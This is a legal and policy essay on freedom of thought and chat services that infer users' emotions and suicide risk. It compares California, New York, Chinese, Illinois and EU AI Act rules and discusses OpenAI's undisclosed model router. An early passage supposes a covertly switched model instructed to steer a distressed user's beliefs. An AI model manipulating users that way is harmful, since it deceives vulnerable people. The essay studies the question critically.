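OpenAI's router is a real example of concealment. In September 2025, users complained that ChatGPT switched models without notice, and OpenAI's Nick Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Turley's reply addresses part of the complaint, and OpenAI had already announced that it would route some conversations. But Shaheed's test for concealment includes whether a service clearly notifies users when and why it displays or removes content. A user who did not suspect a switch had no reason to ask about it, and the student would not learn from an announcement on a company website that her own remark had triggered one.

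One user found that the router also reacted to harmless messages. If a harmless message about a bereavement triggers a switch, the service has misjudged the user's state of mind, but that error does not by itself make the new reply manipulative. Such errors mean that any concealment also affects many people who were never in distress.

An undisclosed switch probably does not, on its own, alter thought impermissibly. The student receives an answer from another model and remains free to reject it. The switch is more serious if the second model is instructed to steer her towards or away from a particular belief, because she would judge its advice as if it came from the model she had chosen. To assess this, a reviewer needs the second model's instructions as well as the router's logs.

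OpenAI could remove much of the concealment by labelling each switched reply, but the wording would need some care. A label naming only the new model would leave the student guessing why the switch happened, while one reading "you seem distressed" would reveal an inference about her mind that might be wrong, at a moment when she might be inclined to believe it.

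## Deciding who is bound, and what laws that require detection change

Human rights treaties bind the states that join them. OpenAI cannot join the ICCPR, and the European Convention lets individuals bring cases only against its member states. If a company secretly steered the man away from his belief about his television, he might have a claim under consumer or data protection law, but he could not sue the company at the European Court of Human Rights for violating his freedom of thought.

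Shaheed treats the right as a matter for both governments and non-state actors. He reports accounts of non-state actors altering people's thoughts through practices such as coercive proselytism and involuntary treatment, and he addresses recommendations to them as well as to states. On this view, a company may also violate the right, but the user still needs a rule that a court or regulator can enforce against the company.

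### How treaty rights reach a company

The most developed way to apply the right to companies is through a state's positive obligations, which are its duties to protect a right against others as well as to respect it. The UN Human Rights Committee explained in General Comment No. 31 (2004) that the ICCPR has no direct effect between private parties, but that a state may violate it by failing to take appropriate measures against private conduct that impairs people's rights. The Committee limited this to rights that can sensibly apply between private parties. Freedom of thought seems to qualify, since a company can manipulate a person much as a government can.

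The European Court of Human Rights has applied the same idea to typed messages. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company monitored an employee's Yahoo Messenger account, found personal messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The Court held that Romania had violated his right to privacy because its courts had not properly checked, among other things, whether the company had warned him about the monitoring and its extent. The company was not a party to the case. A similar case about a chat service would also be against a government, which might have to change its law if the user won.

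It is less clear whether an absolute right stays absolute on this route. In *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), British Airways had stopped one of the applicants, an employee, from wearing a visible cross. The Court asked whether British law had struck a fair balance between her freedom of religion and the airline's interests. If it asked the same question about a company that manipulates its users' thoughts, it would weigh the company's interests against the users' freedom of thought, and that freedom would no longer be absolute, which is what makes it valuable.

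But *Eweida* concerned the outward manifestation of belief, which a state may limit. A closer comparison is *A. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned the absolute ban on inhuman treatment. A jury had acquitted a man who beat his stepson with a garden cane and argued that this was reasonable punishment. The Court found a violation because English law had not protected the boy adequately, and it did not weigh the stepfather's interests against the boy's. By analogy, a state should at least have an effective law against the worst private interferences with thought. It would not have to prevent every such interference, because positive obligations generally require reasonable measures rather than guaranteed results.

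ODIHR's policy brief describes a broader positive duty to create an environment in which people can think freely. It recommends that states require human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system, but the brief does not bind states or companies.

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) address companies directly. Under them, a company should respect all internationally recognised human rights, including those in the ICCPR, whether or not the local government does. It should investigate how its products affect those rights, prevent or reduce any harm, and help remedy the harm it causes. Where national law conflicts with these rights, it should look for ways to honour them anyway. People can use the Principles to judge a company's conduct, and a company may bind itself to them by contract, but no court enforces the Principles themselves.

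EU law has more force. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. It reaches companies mainly through legislation, such as the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, which courts must interpret consistently with the Charter. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed people to rely on a few Charter rights directly against private parties, including the ban on religious discrimination in *Egenberger* (2018), a dispute over a job with a church organisation. It has not done the same for freedom of thought, so the legislation is the better starting point for a user with a complaint about a chat service.

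The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A state that joins may either apply the convention's duties to all other companies or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention does not give users a court to complain to. It can therefore oblige a government to have some policy on companies' chat services, but it leaves much of the policy's content to the government.

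None of these routes is needed when a public body runs the service. A state school that screens its pupils' chats is acting for the state, even if it bought the software from a private supplier. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies.

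### When a statute orders the inference

The state's position changes again when it orders a company to draw an inference. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law requiring telecommunications companies to keep data about their customers' communications. The companies stored the data, but the Court attributed the interference to Bulgaria because its law required the storage. The Court took the same approach in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), which concerned a law requiring services such as Telegram to store their users' messages. The EU's Court of Justice had already struck down a directive requiring data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), holding that the duty to retain data was in itself an interference with privacy.

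These cases concern privacy and data storage, but their reasoning depends on the law having required the company's conduct. That reasoning applies equally well to a law requiring companies to infer something about their users' minds.

Suppose a helpline banner appears after the student writes that she wants to disappear. If the company chose to screen her message, a court would ask whether the state had done enough to protect her from the company. If a statute required the screening, the court would ask whether the state may interfere with her mind in this way. Necessity would be a defence only if the screening affected her privacy and nothing more.

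Attribution identifies who is responsible but does not prove that anybody has violated the right. A law that required only a banner the student could dismiss would probably pass the tests for forced disclosure, punishment and alteration. A law that required the service to report her to a public authority would be much harder to defend.

A statute also makes the state responsible only for what it requires or encourages. If a law required a banner only for people who may be suicidal, Anthropic's practice of also showing one to novelists who write about suicide would remain its own choice. But it may be hard to tell whether the law encouraged that choice, because a company that faces damages for missing a suicidal user, but not for wrongly flagging a novelist, has good reason to lower its threshold for showing the banner.

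The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railway companies to run some drug and alcohol tests on their employees and permitted others. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government action, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and sought access to the results. A state that encourages detection and asks for the findings may therefore be responsible even for detection that its laws don't require.

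California's duties also depend on location, since they apply to operators that make a chatbot available to users in the state. If a company runs the same detector on a student in Dublin because one worldwide system is cheaper, neither Californian nor Irish law requires the inference about her. She would have to rely on Ireland's positive obligations and EU legislation for protection.

The treaties also bind some of the governments that have legislated more than others. The United States joined the ICCPR in 1992, and the treaty extends to every part of a federal state, so a California or New York law can put the United States in breach. But the United States declared that the treaty's main rights are not directly enforceable in its courts, and it has not accepted the individual complaints procedure. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 18 does not bind China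 as a party, though it is still a useful standard for assessing China's rules.

### California's duty to respond to what a user expresses

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), an operator may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

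A "companion chatbot" is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so a bot that only tracks parcels is not covered. ChatGPT probably is, because it can remember earlier conversations and people use it for company as well as work.

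On a strict reading of "expresses," the duty to refer the student would not arise, because her remark about disappearing does not mention suicide. A law limited in this way mostly avoids conflict with the unstated-thought view.

Other parts of the statute make it harder to rely on the strict reading. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which SB 243 does not define. Ideation is a state of mind, so a company could reasonably conclude that it has to measure more than explicit statements. A person injured by a violation can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs, so an operator that receives an ambiguous message will usually find it safer to make a referral than to do nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises SB 243 as requiring protocols to detect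 suicidal ideation that users express. This supports a duty to look for such statements, but still limits that duty to what users express.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports may not contain personal information about users, and the office must publish data from them. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have counted how often operators detected signs of suicidal ideation in users and required regular independent audits. The enacted version counts the operators' own referrals, which is better for privacy, but the number will be hard to interpret. The less precise suicide detector in the earlier example would flag 11,335 of a million users.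 If each of them received one referral, the state would learn the total but not that most of the flags were wrong.

Two of SB 243's duties require no inference about anyone's mind. A chatbot that a reasonable person might mistake for a human must come with a notice that it is artificial, and an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Lawmakers could likewise approach suicide prevention by requiring a permanent helpline link for everyone. The link would be less noticeable at the critical moment, but no machine would have to assess anyone's mental state.

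### California's new duty to alert parents

California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that an operator will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans. OpenAI supported it.

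California statutes passed in a regular session normally take effect on the following 1 January, which would be 1 January 2027 for SB 1119, unless the text sets another date. A reviewer should therefore check the date of each duty. SB 1119 also amends section 22602 of the state's Business and Professions Code, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). That section contains SB 243's referral duty, so a 2027 assessment should use the amended version.

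The new duty differs from a referral because another person receives the result. If the student were sixteen and the service wrongly concluded that she had threatened to harm herself, she might have to explain to her parents what she had been thinking. The state would share responsibility for the disclosure because a statute would have led to it. Her age strengthens her claim to protection, but also the argument for involving a parent.

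### New York's narrower law

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. Section 1701 of the state's General Business Law requires an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by a user (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). If the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline, but the section does not require a report to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

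The duty to detect is more explicit than California's, but the law covers fewer services. To count as an AI companion, a service must simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. An app that acts as a friend would normally do all three. The provider of a general assistant that seldom asks about feelings unprompted could argue that the law doesn't cover the assistant.

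Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the New York law does not define an "expression" of self-harm, or what is "reasonable" beyond the crisis referral. A company could read "expression" to include or exclude the student's remark. The narrower reading better protects freedom of thought but is riskier for the company, so it would help if the attorney general published guidance on borderline messages.

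The original bill would have covered more of what users might be thinking. Its title, as given in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025), includes possible physical harm and possible financial harm to others. Section 1701 contains no duties concerning those harms. Neither it nor SB 243 requires a service to decide whether the teenager sympathises with an attacker or plans to imitate one. A service that makes that judgement does so by choice or under another law, such as one requiring it to notify the police.

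### China's duties to notice emotion and dependence

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services require a service to respond to a user's emotional state as well as to stated plans. Five government agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work and study tools unless those tools offer such interaction. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the measures apply to providers based abroad.

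The draft of December 2025 was more intrusive. Article 11 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence. If a user said they intended to attempt suicide, a human had to take over the conversation. If a user presented a major safety risk, Article 23 required the provider to restrict or suspend their service, keep records and report to the authorities. "Safety risk" was vague enough that a provider might have reported the teenager for asking about the manifesto.

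The final text omits the draft's express duty to assess everyone's emotions and its duty to report risky users. A full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows that Article 24 now concerns major safety risks in the service itself. The provider must deal with them and keep records, but is not required by the article to report users. English accounts written before April, such as the one by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), describe the draft rather than the law in force.

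The remaining duties still depend on mental-state inferences:

- If a provider finds that a user is showing extreme emotional swings, it must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that the content comes from AI.
- If a user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as an attempt at suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

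A provider would have a weak case for acting only on what it happens to find, because Article 13 separately requires it to identify the safety risks that users face, and Article 10 requires it to be able to warn about excessive dependence. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, also describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. Removing the word "assess" has therefore changed less in practice than a comparison of the two texts suggests, although dropping the duty to report users is a real improvement.

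These duties apply more easily to the student and the man than the American ones do. She could show extreme emotion without mentioning suicide, and he might grow dependent on the model he talks to about his television but never express a wish to hurt himself. People rarely say they are dependent, so a service has to infer it from how often and how intensely they write.

Providers must also send safety assessments to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessments must cover how the provider identifies users in extreme situations and intervenes. The regulator shares them with other government departments. The measures do not require the assessments to name users, and they generally forbid giving users' interaction data to third parties, except where the law provides otherwise. Providers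 must also cooperate with official inspections. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the state will not obtain individual conversations.

If a state party to the European Convention adopted the Chinese measures, the inferences they require would be attributable to that state. A reply openly meant to calm the user would be fairly easy to defend. The duty to detect dependence would be harder to reconcile with the absolute right to freedom of thought, since it obliges a company to monitor users' attachment even when they have not mentioned any danger. The government could argue that the resulting reminder is trivial, which would be a good argument on the severity criterion.

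### Illinois's ban on detecting mental states

Illinois has taken nearly the opposite approach, but only for therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. That term covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and others with an Illinois licence to provide therapy, but not physicians. A violation can lead to a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

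The ban on detection is not limited to biometric data, so it can cover typed text, and it applies however accurate the software is. A psychologist in Chicago cannot legally let a model judge from a client's messages whether the client is depressed. If the client types the same words into ChatGPT, the ban does not apply, because OpenAI is not a licensed professional.

A separate provision does apply to companies, which may not offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A service that advertises itself as an AI therapist therefore probably violates this provision, whether or not it detects users' mental states. General chat services can reasonably argue that they do not provide therapy, but a company would weaken that argument considerably by marketing its model as a treatment for depression.

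The law regulates a profession and does not create a general right to mental privacy. It still shows that a legislature can ban an inference about a person's mental state without deciding whether the words it is based on count as thought or expression.

### Challenges in the American courts

In November 2026, technology companies and their trade groups sued over related laws on social media. Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging California's restrictions on addictive features for children (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). A trade group is challenging a New York law that requires websites to display warnings written by the state (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The group argues that the law unconstitutionally makes companies deliver the state's preferred message, and compares it to a Colorado measure that a court has already blocked (Law360,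 *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

A chat company could make the same argument about a compulsory crisis referral, but it would be harder to win, because a hotline number is factual and much harder to dispute than a general warning that a product harms mental health. The argument also protects the company's speech rather than the user's thoughts. If a court struck down the referral notice, the company could still screen users' messages for its own purposes, so the ruling would not help the student.

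### What each law requires

| Law | What the service must or must not infer | What must follow | Whether the state receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in effect since January 2026) | Whether a user has expressed suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | A referral to a crisis service | A yearly count of referrals from 1 July 2027, without personal information |
| California, SB 1119 (signed 10 September 2026) | Whether there is a threat of self-harm | An alert to the parents | The alert goes to the parents |
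| New York, General Business Law, section 1701 (in effect since 5 November 2025) | Whether a user has expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm | A referral to a crisis service | The section requires no report |
| China, interim measures (in effect since 15 July 2026) | Extreme emotion, excessive dependence, and clear signs of a threat to life or of major financial loss | Calming content, a reminder that the content comes from AI, or intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Safety assessments describing detection and intervention, with no express duty to name users |
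| Illinois, therapy law (in effect since August 2025) | Licensed professionals must not let AI detect emotions or mental states | A civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation | The law requires no report of clients' mental states |

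## Applying the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, so a user complaining about a chat service does not have to show that a state was responsible. The Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, and on deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority and not just for personal purposes. A student who chats at home is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer, but a school that gives its pupils a chat service is a deployer. OpenAI is a provider even though it is an American company, and it is probably also a deployer of any detector it runs on its own users.

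The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions (Article 5(1)(f)), classes them as high-risk elsewhere (Annex III), and requires deployers to tell people when one is in use (Article 50(3)). The last two rules apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, so they do not cover a classifier that analyzes only typed text. The ban probably does not cover it either, but this is less certain because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data.

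### Current dates

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were delayed. It also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but these bans do not concern emotions.

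| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
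| Annex III, point 1(c) | Classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The first three dates follow from the amended Article 113, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics among the postponed fields. Until December 2027, therefore, a company that infers sadness from the voices of a consumer chat service's users has to tell them that it does so. The rules on emotion recognition require nothing else of the company until then, though data protection law still applies.

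A company that breaks an Article 5 ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority.

### What counts as an emotion recognition system

Under Article 3(39), an AI system is an emotion recognition system if its purpose is to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The fullest official explanation of these terms is in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote to help regulators and companies apply the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

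The relevant purpose is the one the provider intends, which a reviewer can find in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that builds a classifier to find suicidal users clearly intends it to infer emotions or intentions. The model that writes the replies is a harder case, because it may detect sadness only to give a sensible answer. But a provider should not rely too heavily on that argument. The Commission suggests that the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions should prohibit in its terms the banned uses at work and in education, and expects it to act if it learns that a customer is ignoring those terms.

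A system identifies an emotion when it matches, for example, a facial expression to one already programmed into it. It infers an emotion when it works it out from data, as machine-learning systems do. Concluding from a smile that a person is happy is an inference, but only registering the smile or a raised voice is neither identifying nor inferring an emotion. The Commission adds that a company cannot avoid the rules by saying its system detects an angry "attitude" rather than anger.

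The phrase "emotions or intentions" is broad. Recital 18, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, lists examples such as sadness, anger, shame and excitement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The student's despair is an emotion. A plan to kill herself would be an intention, and so would a plan by the teenager to copy the attack. The man's belief that his television sends him messages is neither an emotion nor an intention, at least in ordinary language.

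It is less clear whether detecting the man's illness counts as emotion recognition. In the Commission's view, identifying whether a person is sick does not, but the ban covers a system that detects depression or burnout at work. The difference may be that depression is largely a matter of mood. If so, detecting mania from someone's voice would count as emotion recognition, while detecting a fixed delusion might not.

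Under Article 3(34), biometric data is personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike under data protection law, the data need not be capable of identifying the person. Behavioural characteristics include a person's walk, voice, eye movements and keystrokes. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills. The student's choice of the word "disappear" is none of these, though someone could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic because software can sometimes recognise an author by it.

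### Whether the ban covers typed text

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to market or use "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system", which is limited to biometric data, but the European Commission reads that limit into the ban. The Commission therefore places all systems that infer emotions without biometric data outside the ban. Its example is software that analyses written text to define the style or tone of an article. A service that judges whether a student is suicidal is very different from that software, but a company offering one does not have to rely on the example, because the Commission's exclusion is general.

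The Commission mainly argues that the Act should be read consistently. Annex III and Article 50(3) both use the defined term "emotion recognition system", and under the Act such a system is high-risk if the ban does not apply to it. If the ban covered text, software that infers people's moods from their emails would be illegal at work, but elsewhere none of the rules on emotion recognition would apply to it.

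Recital 44, which explains the ban, also supports the Commission's reading, because it refers to biometric data when describing how these systems can be discriminatory and intrusive. The Commission adds that regulators should interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

The best argument for a wider reading is the Act's wording. The legislators had a defined term available but used different words for the ban in Article 5(1)(f). In the next ban, Article 5(1)(g), on sorting people by characteristics such as race, politics or religion, they included the phrase "based on their biometric data", which Article 5(1)(f) lacks. Recital 44 also ends by calling for a ban on systems that detect people's emotional state at work and in education, without repeating the limit to biometric data. And the Court of Justice has to interpret the Act in the light of the Charter,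 which includes freedom of thought.

The Commission's reading is probably right, mainly because recital 44 presents biometric systems as the problem the ban is meant to solve. But the wording gives the Court reasonable grounds to disagree, so an employer or a school should not assume that the ban excludes systems that use text. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* finds that defining the systems covered is "not entirely straightforward". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding on its page *Prohibited practices* and stresses that each case must be assessed individually.

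### Whether the reasons for the ban apply to text

The Court also considers a rule's purpose. Recital 44 gives three reasons for concern about emotion recognition: it is unreliable, it is intrusive, and employers and schools have power over the people they would use it on.

The recital calls emotion recognition unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. People's use of words varies too, as "I'm dead" and the believer's account of her prayers showed. But a person can type out a plan with a method and a date, which no facial expression can convey. The concern therefore applies fully to a remark like the student's and much less to an explicit statement. Chat companies have not published the error rates that would show whether their classifiers do better than software that reads faces.

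It is harder to say whether inferring emotions from text is less intrusive than inferring them from a face or voice. Users decide what to type, whereas a face or voice can reveal feelings a person is trying to hide. But people also type things they would never show on their faces. Video of the student may suggest that she is sad, while a few pages of her conversation may also suggest why, and what she is thinking of doing about it. An inference from text can therefore be more intimate, even though she has more control over the evidence.

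The imbalance of power does not depend on the type of data. A manager who learns that an employee seems depressed can pass them over for promotion whether the software analysed their face or a month of their typed messages. A pupil who has to use the school's chat service is in a similar position to the employee.

The purpose of the ban therefore favours the wider reading more than the definition does. The main objection to the wider reading is that a chat model has to infer something about a user's feelings to reply sensibly, so a ban on all such inferences could keep ordinary chat models out of schools and offices. The Court could avoid this by limiting the ban to systems whose purpose is to infer emotions. That limit would work well for a separate classifier, but less well for a chat model whose provider has trained it to recognise distress, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT.

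### Whether the ban covers intentions

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, but the definition of emotion recognition systems in Article 3(39) also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions "seems to be left out" of the ban. The European Commission interprets the ban as including it.

Suppose a school installs software that listens to pupils' voices for signs of planned violence. The Commission gives a similar example of emotion recognition, in which a system infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent. If the Future of Privacy Forum is right, the school could lawfully infer that a pupil plans violence but not that the pupil is furious. In practice, the software would probably need to detect the fury to predict the violence, so the school would gain little from being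 allowed to infer the plan.

The two disputes about the ban are connected. The Commission applies the whole definition in Article 3(39), so it reads the ban as covering intentions but not text. A court that followed the exact words of Article 5(1)(f) would reach the opposite result, covering text but not intentions. A school's text classifier would then be illegal if it looked for despair but legal if it looked for suicide plans, which seems strange because the plans are more private. This is another reason to think the Court would apply the definition. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as covering neither text nor intentions. That fits the principle of reading the bans narrowly, but it requires the Court to adopt the part of the definition that excludes text without the part that includes intentions.

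### Voice, typing rhythm and camera input

A chat service may receive other inputs besides typed words. The table shows which inputs are likely to count as biometric data when a service uses them to infer an emotion.

| Input | Biometric data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | No | The Commission excludes inferences from the content of text |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | The Commission names keystrokes |
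| Times and frequency of messages | Probably not | They show how somebody uses a service, not how the person moves |
| A transcript of speech | Probably not | It keeps the words but not the tone |
| The sound of a voice | Yes | Tone, pitch and volume are characteristics of the voice |
| A camera image of a face | Yes | The Commission names facial expressions, although merely counting smiles is not emotion recognition |

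Typing rhythm is easy to overlook because it comes through the same keyboard as the text. Software can record how fast the student types, where she pauses and how often she deletes a word. A detector that used her pauses as a sign of distress would be an emotion recognition system, even though she had only typed.

In voice mode, the answer depends on whether the detector receives text or sound. If the service transcribes the student's speech and a classifier reads only the transcript, it receives the same words she might have typed. The transcript results from technical processing of her voice, but it records none of the voice's characteristics. A model that processes the sound directly may react to a tremble in her voice, and would then be using biometric data. A reviewer should ask the operator which inputs the detector uses, and could also have actors speak the same sentences in calm and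 distressed voices to check whether the number of flags changes.

Some services may combine text with voice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by having one model score the student's words and another score her tone, then adding the scores. The text classifier would become part of an emotion recognition system. It probably would not if the voice component only produced a transcript.

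Camera input also raises the question of purpose. If the student sends a photograph of herself and asks whether she looks tired, the answer is not emotion recognition, because tiredness is a physical state. If she asks whether she looks sad, the model has to infer an emotion from her face. The draft includes a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood, and the Commission considers it irrelevant that only the owner sees the results. But the watch's maker designed it to read moods, while the provider of a chat model may never have intended the model to do so.

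### A chatbot that detects distress at school or work

The European Commission interprets "workplace" and "education institutions" broadly, to include job applicants, volunteers, people seeking a university place, and online work and teaching. In education, the ban depends on whether the institution requires the system. A person may choose to learn a language with an app that recognises emotions, but a college may not require its students to use it. The ban therefore does not apply when a student chooses to use a chat service's voice mode at home, even if she is working on a university essay.

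The ban can also cover one person in a conversation and not another. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not its employees'. There is a limited exception for training. For example, the Commission accepts emotion recognition in role-play for actors or teachers if the results cannot affect their assessment.

The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that they comply with EU rules. The exception does not cover general wellbeing or general stress monitoring, and a system intended to detect burnout or depression remains illegal. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property.

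A system that qualifies must still be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, its scale and the people it covers. The employer or school must consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose, and may not use the data for anything else. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion on the particular use beforehand.

Suppose a school wants a voice chatbot that alerts a counsellor when a pupil sounds suicidal. Preventing suicide appears to count as a safety reason because it protects life, but detecting depression does not, and a flat voice may be a sign of either suicide risk or depression. The school's case would be strongest if the system detected only immediate danger, alerted only trained staff and kept no record of pupils' moods. The school would also have to explain why a permanent helpline link or better access to a counsellor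 would not be enough. A system that monitored every pupil's voice throughout the year would probably fail this test.

If the Commission's reading is correct, the same chatbot would not need the exception as long as it worked only with typed text. Under the wider reading, it would have to meet all these conditions. A cautious school could follow them either way, because they are sensible limits on any screening of children and would protect the school if the Court disagreed with the Commission.

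Annex III has a separate entry for AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and it is not limited to biometric data. Software that scores employees' chats for signs of disengagement could therefore be high-risk even though it is not an emotion recognition system.

### High-risk status

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Companies should therefore treat the draft as a guide to the Commission's thinking and expect some details to change.

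Under the draft, AI companions that work through language are not specifically high-risk, but one could become so if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The European Commission cites point 1(b) of Annex III for this, which covers biometric categorisation, but it appears to have meant point 1(c), which covers emotion recognition.

Another example is close to the teenager's case. The Commission describes a moderation tool that scans text and pictures for illegal or inappropriate content, some of which may reveal a person's political opinions. The tool is not high-risk under point 1(b) because it does not rely on biometric data. A classifier that flags the teenager's typed questions about the manifesto would escape the biometric rules for the same reason. (Article 5(1)(d) separately restricts predictions that a person will commit a crime.)

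The Act allows high-risk systems but requires their providers to manage risks, control data quality and make sure people can oversee the systems, among other duties. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it from the high-risk category. If OpenAI began to flag possible suicide risk from users' voices, the detector would be high-risk even if trained staff checked every flag.

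The Act exempts some systems that do little more than prepare material for a person to assess, but not systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. A detector that assesses each user's emotional state would probably count as profiling.

### The duty to inform

The European Commission published its final guidance on Article 50, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It is also not binding. Deployers must clearly tell everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system, including children, that it is operating, no later than their first exposure. The Commission's example is a message that appears before a computer game starts and tells players that the system records their faces to capture their emotions. The duty applies whether the system works in real time or analyses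 a recording later.

The notice does not have to give the reasons for using the system. If a chat service inferred distress from the student's voice and switched her to another model, a general notice at the start would satisfy Article 50(3). She would know that the service was assessing her emotions, but not what it had concluded or that her trembling voice had caused the switch. The notice would therefore address only part of the concealment that users complained about in the dispute over OpenAI's router.

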